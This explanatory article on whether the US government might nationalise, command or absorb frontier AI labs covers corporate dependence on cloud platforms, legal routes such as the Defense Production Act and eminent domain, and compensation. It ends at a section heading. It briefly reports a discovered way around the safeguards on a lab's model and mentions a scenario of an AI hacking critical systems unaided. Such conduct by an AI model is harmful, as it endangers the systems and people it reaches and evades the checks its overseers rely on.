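# Will governments nationalise frontier AI labs, or will large technology firms gain political power?

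## What nationalisation and state absorption mean

Frontier AI labs are companies, or divisions of companies, that train some of the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Most frontier labs are American, and the US military and intelligence services already use their models. Researchers and officials disagree about whether the US government will take over these companies. Some instead expect governments to become so reliant on a few technology firms that the firms gain power over them.

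Nationalising a company usually means bringing it into public ownership, as many countries did with railways and coal mines in the twentieth century. Most of what governments have done with AI companies so far stops well short of that, so "nationalisation" describes it poorly.

### The labs and the platforms behind them

Few companies can supply the computing power needed to train and run a frontier model. The main suppliers are Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They and Meta are among the large technology platforms, companies that run consumer services or cloud computing (renting out data centres) at very large scale. Google owns its lab, DeepMind, outright. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies, but platforms invest in them, rent them computers, resell their models and compete with them.

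Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing described its cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Sales of Claude through Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in the lab and Google about $23 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. In a confidential version of the prospectus, quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), Anthropic said that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and harm its access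 to computing power.

OpenAI's tie to Microsoft is older and has loosened. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that Microsoft held a stake of roughly 27 per cent and that OpenAI would buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Under terms Microsoft (2026) published the following April, OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft's stake had fallen to 24 per cent by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

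Even so, neither company could easily leave the other. OpenAI told prospective investors that Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to a CNBC report cited in Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a 'risk factor' in its business*. An OpenAI spokesperson called the statement a standard legal disclosure. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that OpenAI in turn brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to the end of September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue and more than it earned from Xbox or from search and advertising.

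Officials can usually put pressure on the company that hosts a lab's model as well as on the lab itself, and the host can report concerns to them. In 2026, Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted officials to a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, describes this as a sign that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI.

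### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known prediction of a state takeover is in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published in June 2024. AGI means AI that can do knowledge work at least as well as people. In the chapter *The Project*, Aschenbrenner wrote that he expected the United States to have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

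In Aschenbrenner's scenario, models improve in leaps until a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that hacks critical systems unaided, convinces scientists and officials that the technology will decide wars. The leading labs then merge, more or less "voluntarily". Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. He gave four main reasons for a government project: only a state could keep Chinese spies from stealing the models; no chief executive should have sole command of what would amount to a weapon; commercial rivalry would push companies to neglect safety; and only a government could assemble an alliance of democracies and enforce limits on other countries. He called his main claim descriptive, although the same chapter presents the project as the only sane choice.

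He was vaguer about the project's legal form. He wrote that it "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization". It might be a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government, or a set of contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The forecast could therefore come true without any change in ownership, which makes it hard to judge whether it was right.

Kannegieter (2024) objected two months later that the timetable rested on assumptions about AI progress that needed more scrutiny. Since then, the technical part of the forecast has proved more accurate than the institutional part. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which is close to the kind of warning Aschenbrenner had in mind. The labs have not merged, but Aschenbrenner's deadline has not yet passed.

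*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, includes a national project among its four scenarios. In this scenario, "US National Project", the US government races to build advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. In "Light-Touch", which resembles the present, private companies carry on with limited intervention. Barnett and Scher consider both unacceptably dangerous and favour an internationally agreed halt. They also doubt that Light-Touch can last, since they expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic weight. Most forms of greater involvement fall short of a national project.

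### Ownership, decision and dependence

The word "nationalisation" combines three separate questions. The first is who owns the firm, and so takes its profits and bears its losses. The second is who decides what it does, including which models it trains, when it releases them and whom it refuses to serve. The third is whether the state or the firm could manage without the other, what it would lose and how long it would need to adjust.

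Anthropic shows that owning part of a company, holding its votes and having influence over it can be separate. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) sets out who held the votes when the company listed its shares in November. The seven co-founders hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another, which elects four of the seven directors. Investors who paid $81.3 billion for ordinary shares cannot outvote either. Before the listing, Amazon held what it called "nonvoting preferred stock" in a filing quoted by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Yet Anthropic trains and runs its models in Amazon's data centres, and says that moving that work elsewhere would be costly and slow, so Amazon can have influence as a supplier even without a vote.

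A government can stand in any of these positions, and the main terms of the debate differ by which one they describe.

*Nationalisation* means the state takes ownership of a company or takes command of it by law. By this definition, a government that runs a lab through emergency powers has nationalised it, even if the shareholders keep their shares.

In *soft nationalisation*, a company stays privately owned while the state gradually gains control over its decisions. The state might first require the company to report large training runs, then obtain early access to new models, and later gain a veto over their release. Because no single step transfers ownership, people can disagree in good faith about whether the process has begun.

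In *state absorption*, a firm stays private but becomes part of how government works through contracts, shared systems, staff or tasks. The term describes a growing dependence and leaves open which side gains power from it. In *state capture*, private firms shape the state's rules and decisions to suit themselves. All of this can happen to one company at once. For example, a lab might lose the final decision on releases to one agency while its lobbyists draft another agency's purchasing rules.

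Some writers use "nationalisation" for nearly all forms of state involvement. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, includes equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government orders, export controls, the allocation of computing power and national-security vetoes, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. The list shows how many ways a state can become involved. But a veto takes a decision away from a company, while a subsidy may give it money without conditions, so using one word for both obscures who is in charge. Kalash himself warns that a firm might welcome a small public stake as political insurance. The Cairo Review more usefully separates custody of the models, authority over their release, control of access and the final right to decide, and places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum.

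### Four test cases

The definitions are easier to judge against arrangements that already exist or that someone has proposed.

| Arrangement | Who owns it | Who decides | Who could manage without the other | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned lab | The state | The state | The state still needs private chips and data centres | Nationalisation |
| Private arms maker | Shareholders | The state for weapons, the firm for the rest | Neither side, in the short run | State absorption, often with soft nationalisation |
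| Regulated utility | Shareholders | The firm, within published rules | Neither side: customers need the service, and the firm cannot move its network | Regulation |
| Firm running a service the state can no longer run | Shareholders | The state on paper | The firm, if it has other customers | State absorption, with a risk of capture |

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published on Schneier on Security, proposes that Congress turn the two companies into public agencies, oversee their research as it does that of the national laboratories, and have their models run like a public water or electricity supply. The government would then own the labs and formally control their decisions, but this would do little to reduce the labs' dependence on their suppliers. At its listing, Anthropic had commitments of about $895 billion for purchases and leases,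 nearly all for computing, with some $70 billion due within a year. A public Anthropic would need the same machines from the same suppliers, unless the government took over the suppliers too.

Aschenbrenner and the Cairo Review both use the arms industry as a model. The review describes it as "private ownership, public dependence", with security clearances, mandatory reporting and priority for the government in a crisis. But treating a lab like an arms company would interfere with its ordinary business much more than it does with Boeing's. Boeing, as Aschenbrenner noted in Situational Awareness, may sell stealth fighters only to the government but can sell airliners to anyone, so the state can control one business without the other. A lab's products are harder to separate. Anthropic's Fable 5 is a public version of Mythos 5, so a restriction that officials impose for national security also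 affects commercial customers.

Soft nationalisation is better defined by who makes the choices than by how heavily officials constrain a company. Regulation sets limits in advance for every firm of a kind and leaves each company to choose within them. A privately owned electricity company, for example, is regulated rather than softly nationalised, even though it has to serve everyone in its area at prices that a regulator approves. Once officials decide case by case, without a published standard, whether a particular AI model may go on sale, the state has taken over that choice from the company.

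Ownership and legal authority explain the last case least. Suppose a ministry hires a firm to run its benefits system and, over some years, lets its own programmers go and retires its old software. The ministry still writes the contract and may cancel it, but if cancelling would stop benefit payments, both sides know that it cannot credibly threaten to do so. This is supplier lock-in, a customer's dependence on a supplier that has become costly to replace. It gives the firm what political scientists call structural power, the influence a firm has because the state needs its investment or services, whether or not it lobbies. Lock-in becomes capture only if the firm uses its position to write the rules. Lock-in also doesn't always favour the firm, since a company that depends on one government contract may fear cancellation more than the ministry does.

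### Why control need not be a fixed sum

"Absorption" is ambiguous because writers use it loosely for two opposite processes. When the Cairo Review discusses whether Beijing will absorb its AI companies, it means that the state would take over the companies. The word can also describe a company taking over work of the state. The British East India Company is an extreme historical example: by the nineteenth century it had a private army and collected taxes. Alpert (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley stopped fighting the state and joined it*, sees American technology companies copying a Chinese model of partnership between corporations and the state, but "joined" and "partnership" also leave unclear which side has control.

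Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, offer a way to keep the directions apart. They define power as the ability of a state or an AI firm to influence, constrain or enable what the other does, through political, economic or technical means. They then sort actions by who acts and by whether the action strengthens or weakens the other side:

| | Strengthens the other side | Weakens the other side |
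|---|---|---|
| **The state acts** | Subsidies, protection from antitrust law, promotion of a firm as a national champion | Fines, audits, export controls, cutting off energy or chips |
| **The firm acts** | Surveillance tools, military systems, better public services | Threats to relocate, lobbying, secrecy about how models work |

Each box has a case study. The European Union weakens firms through laws such as the Digital Services Act, with fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover. The second Trump administration strengthens them by deregulating and by backing Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. The Chinese lab DeepSeek strengthens its government by censoring its models' answers and supplying public services. Meta is the example of a firm weakening the state, because foreign influence campaigns used its platforms in American elections. This case fits least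 well, since the hostile acts were Russian, and Singh and Reuel admit that they cannot distinguish a company that deliberately causes harm from one whose services others use to cause it.

The framework is mainly useful for showing that the state can gain power without the firm losing it. In a single decision, one side's gain is roughly the other's loss. If the Pentagon may use a model for any lawful purpose, the lab has lost its veto, which was the issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. Over a whole relationship, though, both sides can often gain. A government can give a lab contracts and electricity, and the lab can give the government better intelligence, so that both can do more than before. The bargain may harm people outside it, such as rival companies or the citizens under surveillance. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, talk of a race with China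 works this way for American AI firms, bringing them state patronage and letting them present calls for accountability as harmful to the nation.

Both sides can also lose, as when a government excludes a supplier it still needs. The balance can shift after the deal, but Singh and Reuel concede that their framework records only the first effect of an action. A firm that helps a state watch its citizens adds to the state's power at first, but years later the state may be unable to govern without the firm's technology. Each side's dependence on the other therefore has to be reassessed over time. The framework also doesn't measure how much power moves in either direction, so it can show which way an action shifts power but not the net result.

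### The position in December 2026

The US government owns no frontier lab and commands none by law. Under an executive order of June 2026, labs may voluntarily give officials 30 days of access to test or use a model before the public can, though several AI executives reportedly regard this as expected. Officials have also restricted a finished model, quarrelled with Anthropic over limits on military use and discussed taking shares in the labs. In mid-2026 The Cairo Review judged that the United States was not close to formal nationalisation but that soft nationalisation was under way. The labs have also become more expensive to take over. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic's outstanding shares alone were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price in November.

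## How the US government could seize or command an AI lab

The US government has four main legal routes to control of a frontier lab. Congress can pass a law. Officials can buy the company, or take it and pay compensation. The president can invoke emergency powers. The president can also use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law on defence supplies. Ownership would almost certainly need Congress or a purchase. The other routes could let the government direct part of a lab's work while the shareholders keep their shares.

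### An act of Congress

Congress has the broadest power but the slowest procedure. It could create a public agency, transfer the labs' models and data centres to it, and forbid private companies to train models above a certain size. It would have to vote the money to pay the owners for their property, and respect constitutional rights such as free speech. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and then the president's signature.

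Draft AI legislation has so far treated nationalisation as a subject for study. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by her office, presents the bill as a single national rulebook for AI. The draft runs to nearly 300 pages and covers subjects from child safety to data-centre permits. One provision would direct the Department of Energy to study "potential nationalization", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). The foundation, a think tank, opposes the draft and expects this provision, among others, to damage American technology.

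Supporters describe the department's role as testing. In a statement carried by Clarksville Online's *Senator Marsha Blackburn Highlights Growing Support for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, praised the draft for strengthening the department's ability to evaluate the most advanced systems for strategic risks. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would also have the department test advanced models, and then propose how the government could respond, including by nationalisation, if AI far beyond human ability seemed likely to arrive.

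Blackburn worked with the White House on the text, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). In late April she was still calling it a discussion draft, a text that a senator circulates for comment before introducing a bill. Even if Congress passed it, a study would give officials a plan to use in a crisis but no power to seize a lab.

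### Buying or taking a company

The government can offer to buy a company, but the owners may refuse. Anthropic's founders could use their majority vote to block a sale. To force a sale, the government would need eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation". Courts usually set this at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking.

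Officials need legal authority to seize a lab, which in practice means a statute, but they do not need to agree on a price first. Owners who think the payment is too low can sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. A lawful takeover could therefore go ahead while the two sides disputed the price for years.

The price also depends on what the government takes. If it takes all the shares, it gets the company's debts and contracts, including, in Anthropic's case, commitments to pay for computing. If it takes only the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the company keeps those commitments but loses its main source of income, and the owners would claim compensation for that loss. For a temporary takeover, the government would owe something closer to rent. After the army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, the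 Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry* (1949) that the government owed the owners for customers lost during the takeover as well as for the use of the building. In *Pewee Coal* (1951), the court made the government cover operating losses that its control of a coal mine had caused.

OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in March 2026 is a starting point for estimating the cost of a full takeover. For comparison, the federal government spent about $7 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

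| What the government takes | Assumed price | Share of a year's federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at its March 2026 valuation | $852 billion | 12% |
| OpenAI, with an illustrative 30% premium for control | $1.11 trillion | 16% |
| Anthropic, outstanding shares at the November 2026 offer price | about $1.1 trillion | 16% |
| Both companies, without a premium | about $1.95 trillion | 28% |

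The premium is there because buyers of whole companies normally pay more than market value. The table may understate the cost of buying Anthropic, because The Tech Portal valued the company at more than $2 trillion once trading opened.

These sums would buy an asset, so they are not fully comparable to a year's spending on pensions or the army. The government would probably borrow the money. At 4 per cent interest, $852 billion would cost about $34 billion a year, and the state could use any profit OpenAI made to offset that. Part of the money would go to Microsoft, whose 24 per cent stake would be worth about $204 billion at the March valuation.

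No existing budget is close to large enough to buy OpenAI. For the 2027 fiscal year the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in Defense Production Act (DPA) funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That would buy less than 4 per cent of the company. Congress would therefore have to approve the money for a planned purchase. A president who seized a company first and let the courts set the price could try to rely on the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation that pays court awards against the government. But an award this large would be far beyond what the fund normally pays, and Congress could change the law before a judgment came due.

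### How a threat changes the price

The worked example assumes that the market price is a fair guide, but a threat of seizure undermines that assumption. Suppose talk of a takeover reduced OpenAI's value by 30 per cent before officials acted. The owners would then receive $596 billion, and the government would save $256 billion because of a fall it had caused.

Courts try to prevent this by ignoring any rise or fall in price caused by the government's own project. The rule developed mainly in cases about land, where a valuer can compare the threatened plot with similar plots elsewhere. Very few companies resemble a frontier lab, and a threat against one would probably lower the value of the others. Lab valuations also move with each new model and each change in the price of computing, so opposing lawyers could offer plausible figures hundreds of billions of dollars apart.

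OpenAI is also hard to value because its shares do not trade on a public exchange. The $852 billion figure is based on what investors paid for a small part of the company. Such investors often receive protections that ordinary shareholders lack, so the price they paid cannot simply be applied to every share.

The government and the lab's owners would also dispute whether the government must pay for value that its own demand creates. During the Second World War, government demand raised the price of steam tugs, and the government then requisitioned one. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for that increase. If part of a lab's price reflects a belief that the armed forces cannot do without it, officials could ask a court to deduct that part.

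Compensation would be harder to settle if the government regulated a lab before seizing it. The government usually owes nothing when a lawful rule makes a business less valuable. Officials might therefore restrict the release of a lab's best model, then offer to pay only what the company was worth without the right to sell it. The owners would argue that the restriction was the first stage of the taking, and a court would have to decide when the taking began.

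### Emergency powers and the steel case

Declaring a national emergency activates powers that Congress has already written into particular statutes, but does not by itself allow a president to take a company. The best known of these statutes, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, allows the president to freeze property in which foreigners have an interest and to block dealings with them. Foreign funds own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which would give government lawyers an argument for using the act, but freezing those shares would give the government much less power than it would need to run either company.

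Older wartime laws go further. In December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways under a 1916 statute that allowed the president to take over transport systems in wartime. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, still in force, allows the president to place compulsory orders for military supplies with the operator of a "plant, mine, or other facility". If the operator refuses, the government may take possession of the facility and must pay fair compensation. Congress was thinking of physical goods. A court would have to decide whether model weights are among the "articles or materials" covered by the section and whether a lab's rented data centre is its facility.

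The main precedent on seizure without such a statute is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union could not agree on wages with the steel companies and called a strike for 9 April. The evening before, President Harry Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf. The companies sued, a district judge ruled against the government within three weeks, and on 2 June the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three. The government returned the mills, and the workers went on strike.

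Truman based the seizure on the president's constitutional powers as chief executive and commander in chief. *Is Mobilization a Major Question?* (Ward, 2025) describes the case as a limit on power he claimed under the DPA, which is not quite right. The DPA did then contain a procedure for requisitioning property, but the government's lawyers told the court that it was too slow and cumbersome for the crisis. The court decided that no statute authorised the seizure and that the Constitution alone did not authorise it either, leaving open how far the DPA's own powers extended.

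Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has influenced later cases the most. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. He put Truman in the weakest position because Congress had, in 1947, considered and rejected giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes.

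The ruling left room for a future president to defend seizing an AI lab. Congress has never debated and rejected such a power, as it did with seizures to stop strikes, so a president might argue that Congress has been silent. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, thought that a president could act without a statute in a grave emergency if Congress had set no procedure for it. The case also did not settle what the government owed the companies for the weeks it held their mills.

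*Youngstown* is less reassuring for an AI lab than for a steel company because officials could learn a lab's secrets before a court ruled. The steel seizure lasted eight weeks, and the owners got back the same mills. In that time, officials in control of a lab could copy its model weights and study its training methods. A court could order them to delete the copies, but restoring the company's secrets would be much harder.

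### What the DPA allows

The original DPA had seven parts. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including Title II, which gave the government power to requisition property. Of the three that remain, Title I lets the president put defence orders first and direct supplies. Title III offers loans, purchases and subsidies to companies that expand production. Title VII contains definitions and general provisions, including the power to collect information, which the Biden administration used for its 2023 reporting rules on AI. None of the three lets the president take ownership of a company against its will.

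Within those limits, the Defense Production Act is broad. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, observed that it seems to provide for "fairly heavy-handed economic control" and joked that a socialist president should read it carefully. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, objected that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into an all-purpose economic tool. Commanding a lab would require Title I of the act, but most recent uses have been financial or voluntary. When Trump invoked the act for munitions in June 2026, he used a section that helps companies make "voluntary agreements" with the government, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

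Title I of the Defense Production Act contains two main powers, priority and allocation. Priority lets the government require a company to fill a defence order before its other orders, and agencies use it regularly, including for software. Allocation lets the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence, and require a capable company to accept a contract. The government used allocation during the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories, but has hardly used it since.

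Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The next day, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that whether the government can use the act this way depends on what it demands.

The government could most easily defend a demand for *an existing model on its usual terms*. It would get priority over other customers for a product that the lab already sells. A lab with a fixed supply of chips might then have to slow its service to those customers or refuse them. Ward notes that courts have not settled whether a company is liable to them for orders it cannot fill, even though the act contains a clause meant to protect companies that obey it.

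A demand for *an existing model on different terms* is much harder to judge. A lab's contract may forbid some uses, such as mass surveillance, and the government may want the same model without that restriction. Officials would say that the product is unchanged, since its weights and abilities are the same, and that the allocation power lets them set conditions. The lab would say that its limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Commerce Department regulations let a company refuse a priority order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks that neither side is certain to win, but that the breadth of the allocation power tends to favour the government.

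The two sides would also argue about how the lab enforces its limits. Some are only written terms, which take no work to remove. Others depend on software that screens requests or on staff who watch for misuse. The more the lab would have to rebuild to remove them, the more the government's demand resembles an order for something new.

The government has the weakest case for ordering a lab to *train a new model*, or to retrain an existing one to remove its safety limits. By default, the regulations allow a company to reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court, has argued that if Congress had meant to make companies produce things they do not normally make, it would have said so clearly. Some agencies read the act more broadly. The government could also point to the act's definition of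 "services", which includes developing a critical technology item. A lab that already sells customised models to government customers would find it harder to claim that it offers no such service.

Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old procedural law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. In one case, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant such authority. The Defense Production Act expressly allows the government to compel companies, so the government would start from a better position against an AI lab. A lab might also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about how a model responds as speech, a question the Supreme Court has not decided.

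The government may find it easier to use the allocation power on a lab's suppliers than on the lab itself. An order to a cloud company to reserve data-centre capacity for defence work would closely resemble the metal rationing of the 1950s. It would not require anyone to write new software, but it could determine which lab was able to train its next model. No court has ruled on such an order.

### The limits that courts might set

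Any large use of Title I would face the major questions doctrine. Under this rule, which the Supreme Court named in 2022, the executive needs clear permission from Congress for actions of vast economic or political significance. Ward, a Pentagon official who works on the defence industry, points to the court's 2023 decision against cancelling student debt. That programme would have cost between $469 billion and $519 billion, and Chief Justice John Roberts called its effect "staggering". By that measure, commanding a company worth $852 billion or more would also be a major question, although Ward cautions against treating the sums as a fixed threshold.

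The government could reply that Congress passed the DPA precisely so that presidents could direct companies, and that judges have often deferred to presidents on national security. That argument is strong for a priority order but weaker for a demand that a company build something new. Ward thinks that companies with shareholders to protect would sue, and that a mobilisation delayed by years of litigation would have failed even if the government eventually won.

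A company that ignored an order would risk criminal penalties under the act, which are a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A frontier lab could easily pay the fine, but the risk of prison would matter to its managers. Rozenshtein therefore expects a lab to obey under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which judges can do within days.

### Whether the DPA is still in force

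Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, and recently Congress has usually renewed it for short periods. The powers lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended them, first to 30 January 2026 and then to 30 September.

They were renewed again before that date. In early September 2026, Trump signed H.R. 6500, a stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December. It also extends defence production authorities, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The version of the extension in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) changes only the Defense Production Act's expiry date. On 22 October, Trump used the act to open the way for funding oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production,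 refining*.

The powers now expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts again. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that party leaders had no agreed plan at the end of November, but that another stopgap appeared inevitable. If the act lapsed, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, though they could carry out existing ones. *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, from the law firm Haynes Boone, says they could arguably also place new orders under umbrella contracts that already had a priority rating. A lab with such a contract might therefore still be subject to new priority orders during a lapse.

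The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would extend the DPA powers to September 2031 and restrict Title I to national emergencies and natural disasters declared by the president, and to public health emergencies. It would also limit control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but the Congressional Research Service noted that no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August.

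The emergency condition would restrain presidents less than it seems, because a president decides when to declare a national emergency and dozens are already in effect. The time limit might matter more to an AI company, if courts agreed that a model or computing capacity counts as a "material". In June a member of Congress submitted similar wording to the House Rules Committee (2026) as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The bill had passed the House but not the Senate by late October, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

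### Railways, steel and atomic energy compared

The government has taken control of private industry, or kept private industry out, in several ways. Three cases cover most of the range.

| | Railways | Steel mills | Atomic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Freight congestion during the First World War | A threatened strike during the Korean War | The atomic bomb, and the question of who should control it in peacetime |
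| Legal basis | A 1916 statute on wartime transport, then the Federal Control Act of 1918 | The president's claimed constitutional powers | The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |
| Compensation | Yearly rent equal to average operating income in the three years to June 1917 | None settled before the seizure ended | Just compensation for private materials and patents taken |
| Duration | December 1917 to March 1920 | 8 April to 2 June 1952 | Near-total monopoly until 1954; state ownership of nuclear fuel until 1964 |

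Wilson's takeover of the railways is the best legal model for temporarily taking over an AI lab. He had a statute, Congress soon added a formula for paying the owners based on their average operating income over three years, and the owners got their companies back. The formula would work badly for a frontier lab. Railways had steady incomes, so their past average was a reasonable guide to what the owners were giving up. OpenAI lost money in 2024 and 2025 while its valuation rose, because investors were paying for profits they expected later. The formula would set its rent at zero, and the shareholders would certainly challenge that in court.

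Atomic energy is a closer precedent in motive, since the government wanted to keep a dangerous technology out of private and foreign hands. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the state ownership of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. It also made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it. But the government had little private property to take, because the army had paid for the wartime bomb project and already owned its main factories and laboratories. In frontier AI, by contrast, private investors have paid for the models and private companies own most of the data centres.

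The nuclear monopoly also depended on materials that were scarce and hard to produce. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, and officials could count and guard them. But a trained model is a file that someone can copy, so legal ownership would not ensure that the state had the only copy.

Private companies continued to work in the nuclear programme under state ownership. Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state, both under government contracts. The government owned the material, set the production targets, decided who could know what, and paid companies for the engineers and managers it lacked.

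## Why a government might take over a lab, and what it could lose

A government with the legal power to seize a frontier lab might use that power to gain control of a technology with military uses, or because it no longer trusts the lab's private owners to handle the technology safely. It would have to pay compensation, and it would risk ending up with a company that no longer makes the best models.

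### What could prompt a takeover

The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington towards direct control. The first is a model with a widely recognised dangerous ability, such as finding unknown software flaws, making biological weapons much easier to produce, or pursuing long research projects unaided. The pressure would be strongest if the lab itself admitted that the model was unsafe to release. The second is that officials lose track of what the labs are doing, because they hear about a large training run too late or cannot test the result themselves. The third is that the armed forces come to rely on frontier models for cyber operations, targeting or early warning, and then demand guaranteed access and the right to overrule the company. The fourth is a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough or evidence that a rival has built frontier models into its military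 and intelligence systems.

Parts of this list had already come true by mid-2026. Anthropic had withheld Mythos, and the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, reportedly used the model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic also placed engineers inside the agency. For visibility into the labs, officials still depend heavily on what the companies choose to tell them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argued that labs should have to publish signs that AI is speeding up AI development.

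Officials can respond to most of these dangers without owning a lab. They can restrict a dangerous model, inspect a secretive company, or use priority contracts to guarantee the armed forces' access. A foreign breakthrough would give them a stronger reason to merge labs, because merging would pool chips and researchers that are otherwise split among competing companies. According to the Cairo Review, formal seizure is likely only after a crisis, or after reporting rules, conditions on model releases and close integration with defence agencies have all failed.

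The list leaves out domestic politics. In early 2026 Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, predicted that Silicon Valley would bring nationalisation on itself if it took white-collar jobs and refused to help the military, according to Futurism. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said around the same time that it might be better for a government project to build AGI, though he did not think a takeover was very likely on the current path.

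### Whether a state would let a company win

Some people think that governments are bound to step in if AI becomes powerful enough. In *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State*, the pseudonymous writer testdrivenzen complains that people in the field imagine the future as a contest between companies and treat governments as background. Many researchers join the lab they consider most responsible, hoping that it will win. But the winner would have to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, since a careless rival could otherwise cause a catastrophe a month later. To carry out this "pivotal act", as researchers call it, a company would need power over every government on Earth, and testdrivenzen asks why governments would allow that.

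Governments have a motive to prevent it. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, sees the same issue beneath Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, namely who ultimately controls security capabilities that private companies build and operate. But a government has to notice the danger while it can still act, and a lab that used AI to do most of its research could make rapid progress with few people aware of it. Even if officials noticed in time, they could cut off the company's chips or block its releases rather than take it over. The argument therefore gives good grounds to expect intervention, but much weaker grounds to expect public ownership.

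### The case for public ownership

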